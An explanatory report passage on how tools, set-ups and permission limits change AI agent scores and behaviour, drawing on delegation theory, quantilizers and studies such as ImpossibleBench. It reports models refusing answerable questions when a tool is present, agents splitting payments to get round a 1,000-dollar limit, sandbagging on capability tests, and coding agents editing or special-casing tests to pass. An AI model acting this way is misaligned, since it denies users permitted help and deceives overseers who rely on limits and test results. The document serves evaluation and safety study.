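| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 39.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 56.0 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 63.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
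| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |

Unneeded calls may explain much of Llama's loss, but not Flash-Lite's. Flash-Lite failed 76.6% of the time and called the tool only 7.8% of the time, so at least 68.8% of its attempts failed without a call. With no tool, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok called the tool more often than Flash-Lite and still got every question right. Flash-Lite would therefore score higher than Grok on a test that checked only whether models avoid calling an irrelevant tool.

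Flash-Lite's best option was still to answer from memory. It seems to have treated the tool as a sign of which questions it was allowed to answer. That isn't always a mistake, since a developer who builds a weather assistant may want it to decline questions about tax, but a question about anemometers is about weather.

After a model used the tool once, many of its answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Of the 1,056 correct answers lost when the tool became available, 410 were correct again after the model had used it. Another 232 answers that had been correct until then became wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed by only 2.4 points because 74 recovered answers nearly offset 86 new failures.

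Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt, telling the models that tools are optional and don't limit what they may answer, and that they should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question. With the tool available, the average share of correct answers across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. This is good evidence that the models had misinterpreted the tool's presence.

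The instruction also affected the questions that did need the tool. On these, GPT-OSS's tool use fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and the average over all six models rose from 79.7% to 88.2%. A developer would have to test the instruction on their own model to know whether it helps.

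In the study, each model answered each question only once per condition, every domain had only one tool, and four domains repeated some of their questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers, including its own. These weaknesses could not plausibly produce a drop of 76 points. The choice of models is a more serious limit, because all six date from 2025 or earlier. Two of them lost almost nothing, and neither size nor general ability predicted which two. The results therefore show that some models have this problem, but not whether the best current ones do.

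### When a calculator makes arithmetic worse

A tool can also lower scores on the tasks it was made for. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator and school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test. Most versions of the problems included sentences that were on topic but not needed for the answer, such as a remark about someone else's sales.

To see where the calculator helped or hurt, they compared four set-ups. The scores here are for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

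1. The model reasons step by step with no tool and gets 85.44% right.
2. The prompt has the format used for tool calls, but there is still no tool. The score is 84.84%.
3. The model can call a calculator, but the calculator returns a dummy result. The score is 30.64%.
4. The calculator works. The score is 52.08%.

The differences between successive steps add up to the total effect:

$$-0.60 - 54.20 + 21.44 = -33.36.$$

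Making the calculator work raised the score by 21.44 points, but the procedure for calling it had already lowered the score by 54.20. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of loss the tool-use tax.

The 54.20 figure probably overstates the harm from the calling procedure itself. The prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. A model that followed these instructions and then got a dummy result had no good way to continue. Part of the loss therefore comes from the broken calculator, and part of the 21.44 points only reverses that loss.

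The total of 33.36 is more informative because it comes from comparing no calculator with a working one. But the instructions changed along with the tool. The model had to write out its reasoning before its answer when it had no calculator, whereas with one, its final reply had to give the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that this way of adding a calculator did harm, and a better prompt might have avoided much of it.

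Qwen3-4B got 91.0% of the original problems right with no tool and 51.2% with the calculator, so the sentences added to the problems were not the main cause of the drop.

In another version, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini then got 82.2% right, compared with 90.7% when it had no tool.

The calculator also added little, because the models could already do most of the arithmetic. Of the 673 problems that Qwen3-4B solved with the working calculator but failed with the dummy one, it had solved 603 with no tool. That leaves 70 problems out of 2,500 that it solved only with the working calculator.

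Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. The tools searched and read those passages. The table gives the change in percentage points at each step.

| Task and model | Tool-call format | Calling a dummy tool | Making the tool work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
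| Arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotPotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

The total losses on HotPotQA are much smaller, and for the two larger models they could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one wrong step ruins an arithmetic problem, but a model can often answer a factual question from part of the evidence or from memory.

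The researchers also tried to fix the problem with a small program that could make the model call the calculator again before submitting an answer. On problems not used to train the program, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the model also had to reflect on its work in words. Removing the calculator still worked better, with a score of 82.6% on the same problems.

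All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one may do no worse with a tool present. A calculator would also help far more on sums that a model can't do without one.

### A score belongs to a model and its set-up

In both of these experiments, a model's test score depended on the tools and instructions as well as on the model, though evaluators often attribute such scores to the model alone. Scores usually also depend on the budget, meaning how much time, money or text the model may use.

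Let $T$ be the set of all the tools an evaluator has available. Let $P(S)$ be the model's expected success rate on some collection of tasks when it has only the tools in $S$, with the instructions and budget fixed. Then

$$\max_{S \subseteq T} P(S) \;\geq\; P(T),$$

because $T$ is one of its own subsets. The two sides can be far apart. If the calculator is the only tool, Qwen3-4B's results put $P(T)$ at about 52% and the success rate with no tools at about 85%, although the prompts differed too.

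The monotonicity argument still holds for the person who picks the tools, but not for the model that uses them. Adding a tool to $T$ creates new subsets and removes none, so the best subset can't get worse. A developer can therefore keep a large library of tools without harm, as long as they can work out which ones to load. That may take a lot of testing, since even ten tools have 1,024 subsets.

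Unless luck or cheating inflates it, a model's score with every tool available is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. Its score with the best subset of tools under one set of instructions is also a lower bound. Paturi and colleagues raised Llama's score from 38.0% to 83.6% without changing its tools.

The best tools can also differ from task to task. In *InfoMosaic-Bench*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 621 research tasks, once with web search alone and once with specialist tools instead. The specialist tools raised its accuracy from 33% to 40% on maps and from 36% to 46% on video, but lowered it from 53% to 43% on medicine. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 38.2% to 38.6%. However, the same specialist tools raised GLM-4.5's accuracy on medicine by 7 points.

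In an invented example, an agent can be given subsets of one collection of tools, a calculator and a search tool. Half of its questions are arithmetic and half are about current events. The table gives its true success rates.

| Tools | Arithmetic | Current events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 20% | 52.5% |
| Calculator | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Search | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Both | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |

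With both tools, the agent scores 67.5%. The best single choice for all the questions is search alone, at 77.5%. A developer who can tell the two kinds of question apart in advance can raise the average to 82.5% by giving the agent no tools for arithmetic questions and only search for questions about current events.

### Choosing the tools after seeing the results

That 82.5% is an honest score only if the developer sets the rule before seeing how each attempt turns out. Suppose instead that four tool sets make no difference, and the agent has a 50% chance on every question with each of them. An evaluator tries every question with all four and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The reported score will be about

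$$1 - 0.5^4 = 94\%,$$

while a user who gets one attempt per question will see 50%.

Trying several tool sets can be a legitimate method if the answers are easy to check, as with code that has automatic tests. But it uses four attempts per question, so the fair comparison is with four attempts using a single tool set.

Choosing one tool set for the whole test still inflates the score, though by less. Three tools have eight subsets. If the agent's true success rate is 50% with each subset and the evaluator runs 25 tasks per subset, the highest of the eight scores will average about 64%, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. With GPT-5's results from Du and colleagues, picking the better of the two tool sets in each subject would give an overall accuracy of 41.9%, a 3-point gain that may be partly luck. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the tools on one half of the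 tasks and reporting the score on the other half.

### How little 25 tasks can settle

Developers who want to know which tools to keep often remove some and see what happens. Iskandar and Gamez (2026) did this in *Eta Given Delta* with 25 tasks that require an agent to find and fix software faults. Besides basic tools for editing and running code, the agent could read the software's logs, the developers' discussions, and an issue tracker with bug reports and specifications. The table shows how many of the 25 tasks each model solved.

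| Model | All three sources | Logs only | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Iskandar and Gamez conclude that the logs are useful and that the other two sources can be removed. Both conclusions are plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for them. Removing the discussions and the issue tracker raised GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate by 4 points. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the two tools could help or hurt a lot. Reliably detecting a true difference of 4 points would take roughly 2,200 tasks with each tool set.

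GPT-5.3-Codex solved three fewer tasks and Gemini four fewer when the logs were removed as well. Even if every task that changed went the same way, this is weak evidence, because three fair coins all land alike one time in four, and four coins one time in eight. Both models did worse, which strengthens the evidence a little. Iskandar and Gamez also report consistent results from a second run, but repeating the same 25 tasks doesn't show how the agents would do on different ones.

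Their main proposal is a way to judge tools from a record of what the agent did. They define the marginal tool utility of the agent's $i$th call as

$$\Delta_i = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{calls } 1,\dots,i-1).$$

Estimating these probabilities would require restarting the agent many times from each point. Iskandar and Gamez instead used GPT-5.4 to classify, from the record, only whether each $\Delta_i$ was positive. A tool counts as useful if its positive calls outnumber the rest. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the logs had 52 positive calls and 27 others, the discussions had 7 and 42, and the issue tracker had 23 and 53.

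This count ignores how much each call helped. Suppose one of ten searches finds the clue that solves the task and the other nine find nothing. The tool then scores 1 − 9 = −8 and looks useless, although the agent would fail without it. GPT-5.4 itself judged that the issue tracker helped 23 times, so a developer should hesitate to remove it on the basis of its total.

After the removal, the average share of useful calls per task doubled from 36% to 72%. Most of that increase was automatic, because the removed tools had the most useless calls. The agent did not get noticeably better at using the logs, where 66% of its calls were useful before the removal and 67% afterwards. The removal also cut the calls to these sources from 204 to 87, which saves time and money if the two tools contribute nothing.

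### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Some developers already report scores both with and without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 56.8% right without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a page of notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. A Hacker News commenter, in a thread titled *System Card*, listed the scores of its successor, Claude Mythos 5, as 59.0% and 64.5%. The newer model looks slightly better without tools and no better with them, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

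Tools clearly helped these models on average, unlike the models in the earlier experiments. But Claude Mythos Preview's gain of 7.9 points was not due to tools alone. In the run with tools, the model could search the web and run code, but it could also work through up to 3 million tokens while software condensed the conversation.

The totals also don't show whether the model lost any correct answers. A gain of 7.9 points could mean that it answered another 7.9% of the questions correctly and lost none, or that it gained 17.9% and lost 10%. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the results question by question.

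Web search can also make a score too high if the model finds the test's answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check the records for cheating. It also corrected Opus 4.6's own score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% when a better detection method flagged three more cases (Anthropic 2026, system card). So a score with tools is a lower bound on ability only if the evaluator has caught the cheating.

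The set-up can greatly affect the scores of even the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% at about two thirds of the cost when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. Its best score with that software was 99.9%, at a lower effort setting.

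A larger reasoning budget didn't always help, either. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with a little, and 62.7% with the maximum.

ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score because the standard set-up compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while OpenAI's software shows how well its model performs with the features designed for it. The higher score is the better measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do. Someone who read only the standard result would have concluded that the model still couldn't solve a third of the test.

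### When to run a no-tool control

A no-tool control is most useful when a model with tools fails a question and the evaluator wants to conclude that the model doesn't know the answer. Flash-Lite's 23.4% would have been badly misleading without one. For questions like those, a run without tools also usually takes less time and text than a run with them.

To isolate the tool's effect, the evaluator has to keep the instructions and the budget the same in both versions. The evaluator should also run the no-tool version at least twice, because a model may answer a hard question correctly on one attempt and not on the next. Only losses larger than those between the no-tool runs are evidence that the tool hurt performance.

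The no-tool control doesn't work for tasks that are impossible without tools, such as editing files. For these, the evaluator can remove one tool at a time, but needs far more than 25 tasks to detect an effect unless it is very large.

The evidence doesn't justify doubling the length of every evaluation. Two of Paturi and colleagues' six models hardly needed the control, and recent models seem to gain from tools overall, judging by their scores on Humanity's Last Exam. A sensible compromise is to run the control on a random sample of a few hundred questions first. If the model loses a noticeable share of its correct answers when the tools are present, the evaluator can extend the control to the whole test, and the developer can try a clearer instruction before removing any tools.

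## Limiting the choices of an agent with different goals

Shorter lists of tools and sellers helped agents that were choosing badly. A principal can also gain by removing options from an agent that chooses perfectly, if the agent's goal differs from the principal's. The waiter who ordered lobster to earn the commission made no mistake, but the diner would have been better off if the kitchen had run out of lobster.

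That diner could have ordered for himself, but this works poorly when the agent knows something the principal doesn't. In what economists call the delegation problem, the principal cannot see the relevant facts or pay the agent according to results, but can decide in advance which actions the agent may take. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984).

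### A manager who overspends

Suppose a head office lets a branch manager decide how much to spend on repairs. The building needs $t$ million dollars, where $t$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the manager can see $t$. Head office wants to spend $t$, but the manager wants to spend $t + b$, where the bias $b$ is positive and known to both sides. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the amount the manager spends and the amount that side wants.

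With no limit, the manager spends $t + b$ and head office loses $b^2$. If head office fixes the amount instead, the best choice is 1/2, and the average loss is the variance of $t$, which is 1/12.

Head office can also set a cap $c$. The manager then spends $t + b$ if that is below the cap, and $c$ otherwise. For caps between $b$ and 1, the average loss to head office is

$$(c-b)\,b^2 + \int_{c-b}^{1} (c-t)^2\,dt \;=\; (c-b)\,b^2 + \frac{b^3 + (1-c)^3}{3}.$$

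The first term covers the cases in which the manager stays below the cap, and the second covers the rest. Raising the cap changes the loss at the rate $b^2 - (1-c)^2$, so the loss falls until $c = 1 - b$ and rises after that. Putting $c = 1 - b$ into the formula gives

$$(1-2b)\,b^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}b^3 = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

| Bias | Best cap | Head office's loss, no limit | Head office's loss, best cap | Head office's loss, fixed 1/2 | Manager's loss, best cap |
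|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0833 | 0.0213 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 | 0.1707 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |

With a bias of 0.2, the manager reaches the cap whenever the repairs need more than 0.6 million. In those cases the repairs need 0.8 million on average, so head office would spend 0.8 million, the same amount as the cap, if it knew only that the manager had reached it.

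With a bias of 0.4, a cap does better than either full freedom or no choice, but a head office that considered only those two would give the manager no choice. Once the bias reaches 0.5, giving the manager no choice is best. The manager then always wants to spend at least 0.5, so a cap of 0.5 has the same effect as fixing spending at 0.5, and any higher cap only allows more overspending.

The manager would lose nothing without a limit but loses $\tfrac{8}{3}b^3$ under the best cap. This is twice what head office gains, so their combined outcome is worse. Unlike Ann, who benefited in chicken from losing her own option to swerve, the manager is worse off with fewer options.

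The best cap also depends on how much the manager knows that head office doesn't. If the repairs could cost anything up to 2 million and the bias is 0.2 million, the best cap is 1.8 million, and the manager reaches it in 20% of cases instead of 40%. If they could cost at most 0.4 million, head office should fix the amount at 0.2 million. In general, head office should set a tighter limit when the manager's goals differ more from its own, and a looser one when the manager has a larger information advantage. The minimum savings rule that Amador and colleagues recommended is also a cap, because it limits what a tempted later self can spend.

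### Why a cap, and when something else is better

Head office could instead forbid a range in the middle, say from 0.4 to 0.6 million. A manager who wanted an amount in that range would pick whichever end was nearer. In those cases the manager would overspend by as much as before on average, but the amounts would fit the needs less well, so head office's average loss would rise from $b^2$ to $b^2 + 0.2^2/12$.

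According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Holmström proved that the best set of permitted actions in this example is a single unbroken range. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias vary with the facts. They found that an unbroken range is still best if the bias varies only a little, but that the principal should offer just two actions if it varies a lot. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set for a wider class of problems and showed that it is an unbroken range when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

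All these results assume that the agent already knows the facts. Ball and Gao studied an agent who has to make an effort to learn them. An agent with little choice has little reason to make that effort, so a tight limit can leave the principal with an uninformed agent. If the bias is small, the principal should set a cap and also forbid the actions around the one the agent would pick without investigating. Staying uninformed is then worse for the agent, so the gap in the permitted actions, which was pure waste in the repairs example, leads the agent to investigate.

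### Applying the theory to AI agents

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this model to AI agents. The cap can stand for a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation. A developer usually doesn't know an AI agent's bias, so they also worked out the best limit when the bias is uncertain. As long as no possible bias is too large, it is a single cap at

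$$1 - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ is the average squared bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The best cap is then about 0.72, which is tighter than the 0.8 that suits a known bias of 0.2. The principal's average loss is 0.044, compared with 0.037 if the principal could find out the bias and set the cap to match. Asking the agent doesn't help, because a biased agent would claim to be unbiased to get the looser cap.

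Capability tests help only in some cases. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent can't pass a test beyond its ability. If developers set tighter limits for agents with higher scores, a capable agent has a reason to score low. In a version of the model where capability determines bias, Bergemann and colleagues show that testing works as well as knowing the agent's type if more capable agents are less biased, but no better than one cap for everyone if they are more biased.

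Head office could not pay the manager by results, but a developer may be able to change an AI agent's rewards. If the agent loses $2b$ for each unit of its action $a$, it maximises

$$-(a-t-b)^2 - 2ba,$$

which is highest at $a = t$. The agent then does exactly what the principal wants, and the principal has not removed any options or learned $t$. This makes a cap look crude, but the developer has to know $b$, and the new reward has to become part of what the agent actually pursues.

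A developer might instead let a second AI system, a monitor, detect the agent's bias and limit the agent's choices, but the monitor may be biased too. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the agent has no bias 95% of the time and a bias of 0.3 otherwise. Under Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, people lose 0.0045 on average if the monitor can only approve the agent or replace its action with a fixed one. They lose 0.0057 if the monitor can choose any limits, because it then forces unbiased agents to act closer to its own preferences. People may therefore gain by restricting the monitor as well. If the agent is biased 10% of the time instead of 5%, the more flexible monitor is slightly better.

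Another option is to limit what the agent knows. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider doctors who ask an AI system which patients need a risky treatment. The doctors get 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who doesn't. They know that 40% of patients need it, so without further information they treat nobody and get 0.

The doctors then give the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, which is worth 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. The report matches the known 40% overall, so the doctors can't detect the lie. They treat the larger group, none of whom need it, and their payoff is −0.6 per patient. If the attribute picked out only 1%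 of patients, the AI could raise or lower the payoff by at most 0.01. How much information the doctors should give the AI depends on how likely they think it is to be hostile.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines which decisions a principal should delegate. A principal willing to delegate any decision needs an agent with nearly identical goals, because almost any difference in goals would change the outcome of some possible decision. But if the principal delegates only certain kinds of decision, they can accept larger differences when the agent is better informed or can do more.

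In one of their examples, Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open the same three and two better ones. If each faces one of their boxes at random and opens it only when that looks worthwhile, Bob earns 1.9 on average and Alice earns 0.67. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob charged her a fee of 1. Limiting Bob to her three boxes would eliminate that gain. But Herrmann and colleagues note that an agent's additional options can also make things much worse if they are bad for the principal.

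### A flawed measure of success

An agent's goal can also differ from its principal's because the principal described the goal badly. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program and scores the agent by how many automated tests the program passes.

| Action | Score | Worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 6 | 5 |
| Proper repair | 8 | 9 |
| Delete the failing tests | 10 | 1 |

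If the agent can only choose between the patch and the repair, it makes the repair, and the developer gets 9. If it can also delete the tests, it deletes them, and the developer gets 1. The agent's score rises from 8 to 10, as the monotonicity argument predicts. The agent has calculated every score correctly, so more thinking time or a second opinion about the scores would not change its choice.

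Extra options can help even when an agent chooses by a flawed measure. In the section on search, the scores were noisy, but when the options' values varied at random, the agent chose a more valuable option from a longer list. Extra options do harm when they score far above their worth, and a more capable agent may find more of these.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed measure of outcomes. They assume that the vast majority of possible outcomes are almost worthless to the designer. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what they want.

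Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Serious damage would take a competent agent, since one acting at random would struggle to get even one change to the software accepted and would probably cause only small problems. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their argument concerns agents that could make the world very different from today's, so it is a warning about very advanced systems more than about current ones.

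### Quantilizers

The developer in the coding example could remove the option to delete tests, but only after thinking of it. Jessica Taylor (2016), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard an agent selects instead of what it can select. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent, called a quantilizer:

1. The designer picks a base distribution, such as how often a human would take each action.
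2. The agent ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative frequencies.

Suppose human engineers make a quick patch 90% of the time, make a proper repair 9.9% of the time, and delete the tests 0.1% of the time. The top 10% consists of all the repairs and all the deletions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ deletes the tests 1% of the time and makes a proper repair 99% of the time.

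| Agent | Deletes the tests | Average worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the engineers | 0.1% | 5.39 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1% | 8.92 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | 8.20 |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | 100% | 1.00 |

The guarantee follows from the third step. A quantilizer takes any given action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If $C$ is a cost that is never negative, then

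$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[C].$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times that of imitating the engineers. If deleting the tests costs 1,000 dollars, the average cost is 1 dollar for imitation, 10 dollars for the quantilizer, and 1,000 dollars for an agent that maximises its score. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are costly. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy that limits costs in this way.

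The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If engineers under pressure delete tests 20% of the time, the top 10% consists entirely of deletions, and the quantilizer always deletes tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example of both patterns, using a different way of adjusting how strongly a system optimises. Before any optimisation, the average true reward was 0.31. When the score overrated rare, poor outputs, stronger optimisation raised the true reward to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. The true reward fell from the start when the score overrated an output that was already common.

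MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. The coding example suggests one reason. Engineers who delete the tests 0.1% of the time have a 10% chance of doing so at least once over 100 separate repairs, while the top-10% quantilizer has a 63% chance.

The limit also applies to good actions. If human researchers would try a brilliant experiment once in a million attempts, a top-10% quantilizer would try it at most once in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers for a similar reason, arguing that they would reduce performance across the board and are unlikely to be worth that loss. That seems right for work whose value comes from finding what people would not have tried. For routine repairs, where ordinary engineers already do well, a quantilizer would lose much less performance.

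### Where limits fail

To remove the right options, the principal must know which ones are dangerous. In the repairs example, this is easy because the options lie on a single scale. Even if head office doesn't know whether the manager's bias is +0.2 or −0.2, it can allow anything from 0.2 to 0.8 million and lose only 0.0293 in either case. A manager who overspends never wants less than 0.2, and one who underspends never wants more than 0.8, so each limit affects only the manager it is meant for. A coding agent can cheat on a test in many ways that don't lie on a single scale, so the developer has to think of each one or permit only actions known to be safe.

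The agent may also reach the same result through actions that are still allowed. A manager with a cap of 0.8 million per invoice can submit two invoices. A coding agent that can't delete tests might rewrite them to always pass, which scores just as well and may be harder to notice. A limit therefore has to apply to something the principal can measure and the agent can't easily split up or relabel, such as total spending instead of spending per invoice.

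An agent may keep its influence after losing its power to act. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager must approve every decision. For example, an agent that may only recommend repairs can still show the manager two expensive plans and leave out the cheap one.

Finally, a cap can become unsuitable when circumstances change. Suppose head office sets a cap of 0.8 million for a manager with a bias of 0.2, and then acquires an older building whose repairs need between 1 and 2 million. The manager spends 0.8 million every time, and head office's average loss is 0.573, about 14 times what it would lose with no cap. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that nobody can list every future situation. The outcome in an unlisted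 situation depends largely on who has the right to decide what to do. If head office keeps that right, the manager can use an engineer's report to ask for a higher cap, much as SEED's clients could use a hospital bill to withdraw early.

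## Payment and coding agents with restricted permissions

The repairs manager exceeded head office's preferred budget because the manager wanted to spend more. An LLM agent may exceed a limit without wanting to spend more, just because a user asks for a payment and the agent has a tool that can make it. A developer can restrict the agent's permissions, which determine the tools it can call and what each tool will do for it. These restrictions can prevent harm, but they can also stop the agent from doing its job.

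### A payment agent with a 1,000-dollar limit

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) put two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in charge of transfers at a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Some requests were plain, while others called the transfer an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

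Each model received the same 250 requests three times: with no tools, with a transfer tool that carried out forbidden transfers, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. There were 1,500 runs in total. The table shows how often the models made or attempted a forbidden transfer when they had the tool.

| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Called an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
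| Required arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Described an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never broke the rules in what it wrote. Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a primary cause of unsafe behaviour, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because a model with no transfer tool can't make a transfer. The experiment therefore compares what the models wrote without tools to what they did when they had them. A fairer control would have had the text-only model fill in a transfer form for a clerk to process.

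In the paper's results, Mistral broke the rules in text in 2% of the requests that claimed authority, 18% of those that required arithmetic and 18% of the emergencies, although the abstract also reports perfect compliance in text for both models. Mistral's rate in emergencies was the same with the tool as without it. Yu and colleagues attribute most of these text violations to Mistral misreading the rules.

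Both models are also old (Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024), so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The Llama results still support the narrower claim that a model can apply a rule correctly in conversation and break it when it has a tool. A developer therefore can't confirm that a payment agent is safe by chatting with it.

### Attempted and completed violations

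When the bank blocks a forbidden transfer, the agent has attempted a violation but not completed it. On requests that required arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations 82% of the time when the tool blocked them and completed them 41% of the time when it didn't. They interpret the gap as harm the block prevented. But the 41% comes from the version of the tool that blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain why the rate was lower.

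A likelier explanation is that the two percentages count different things. The figures cover 100 runs, presumably 50 with each version of the tool. If Llama broke the rules equally often with both versions, in 41 of 50 runs each, then it broke them in 82 of the 100 runs, and the money moved in 41 of the 100.

Completed violations measure the safety of the whole system, while attempted violations are better evidence about the model. A developer who counted only completed violations would see none with the block in place, and might then give Llama a second payment tool without the block. Counting attempts can overstate the risk, because an agent that tries a forbidden transfer may do no harm while the block works.

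The block also has to catch payments split into smaller transfers. In one of the paper's examples, a model with the unblocked tool responded to a request for 2,000 dollars by sending 1,000 dollars twice. A check on the size of each transfer would allow both. Yu and colleagues assumed a block that catches every violation, but a real bank would have to track totals to catch this one.

### Coding agents and the tests that grade them

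A payment agent that breaks its limit may only be doing what the user asked, but coding agents sometimes break rules to make unfinished work look finished. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the automated tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 5 when the instructions said 4. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

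On tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test required a wrong answer and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second one. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected answers.

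Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests in two ways:

- **No access.** Successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The researchers call these tests hidden, but the agent couldn't ask to see them, so this is removal and not hiding.
- **Read-only access.** The agents could read the tests but not change them. They did about as well on the original tasks as with full access, and could no longer cheat by editing.

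Read-only access worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because Claude models mostly cheated by editing tests. It worked less well on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which often cheated by writing special code and could still do so.

Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, though mainly on simpler tasks. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the tasks based on real software, a similar change reduced its cheating only from 66% to 54%.

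### An extra option that reduced cheating

The strict instruction was for agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the software kept returning failed work for another attempt, so an honest agent could only keep failing. Zhong and colleagues therefore added the option of submitting a short phrase to ask for human help, which ended the task immediately.

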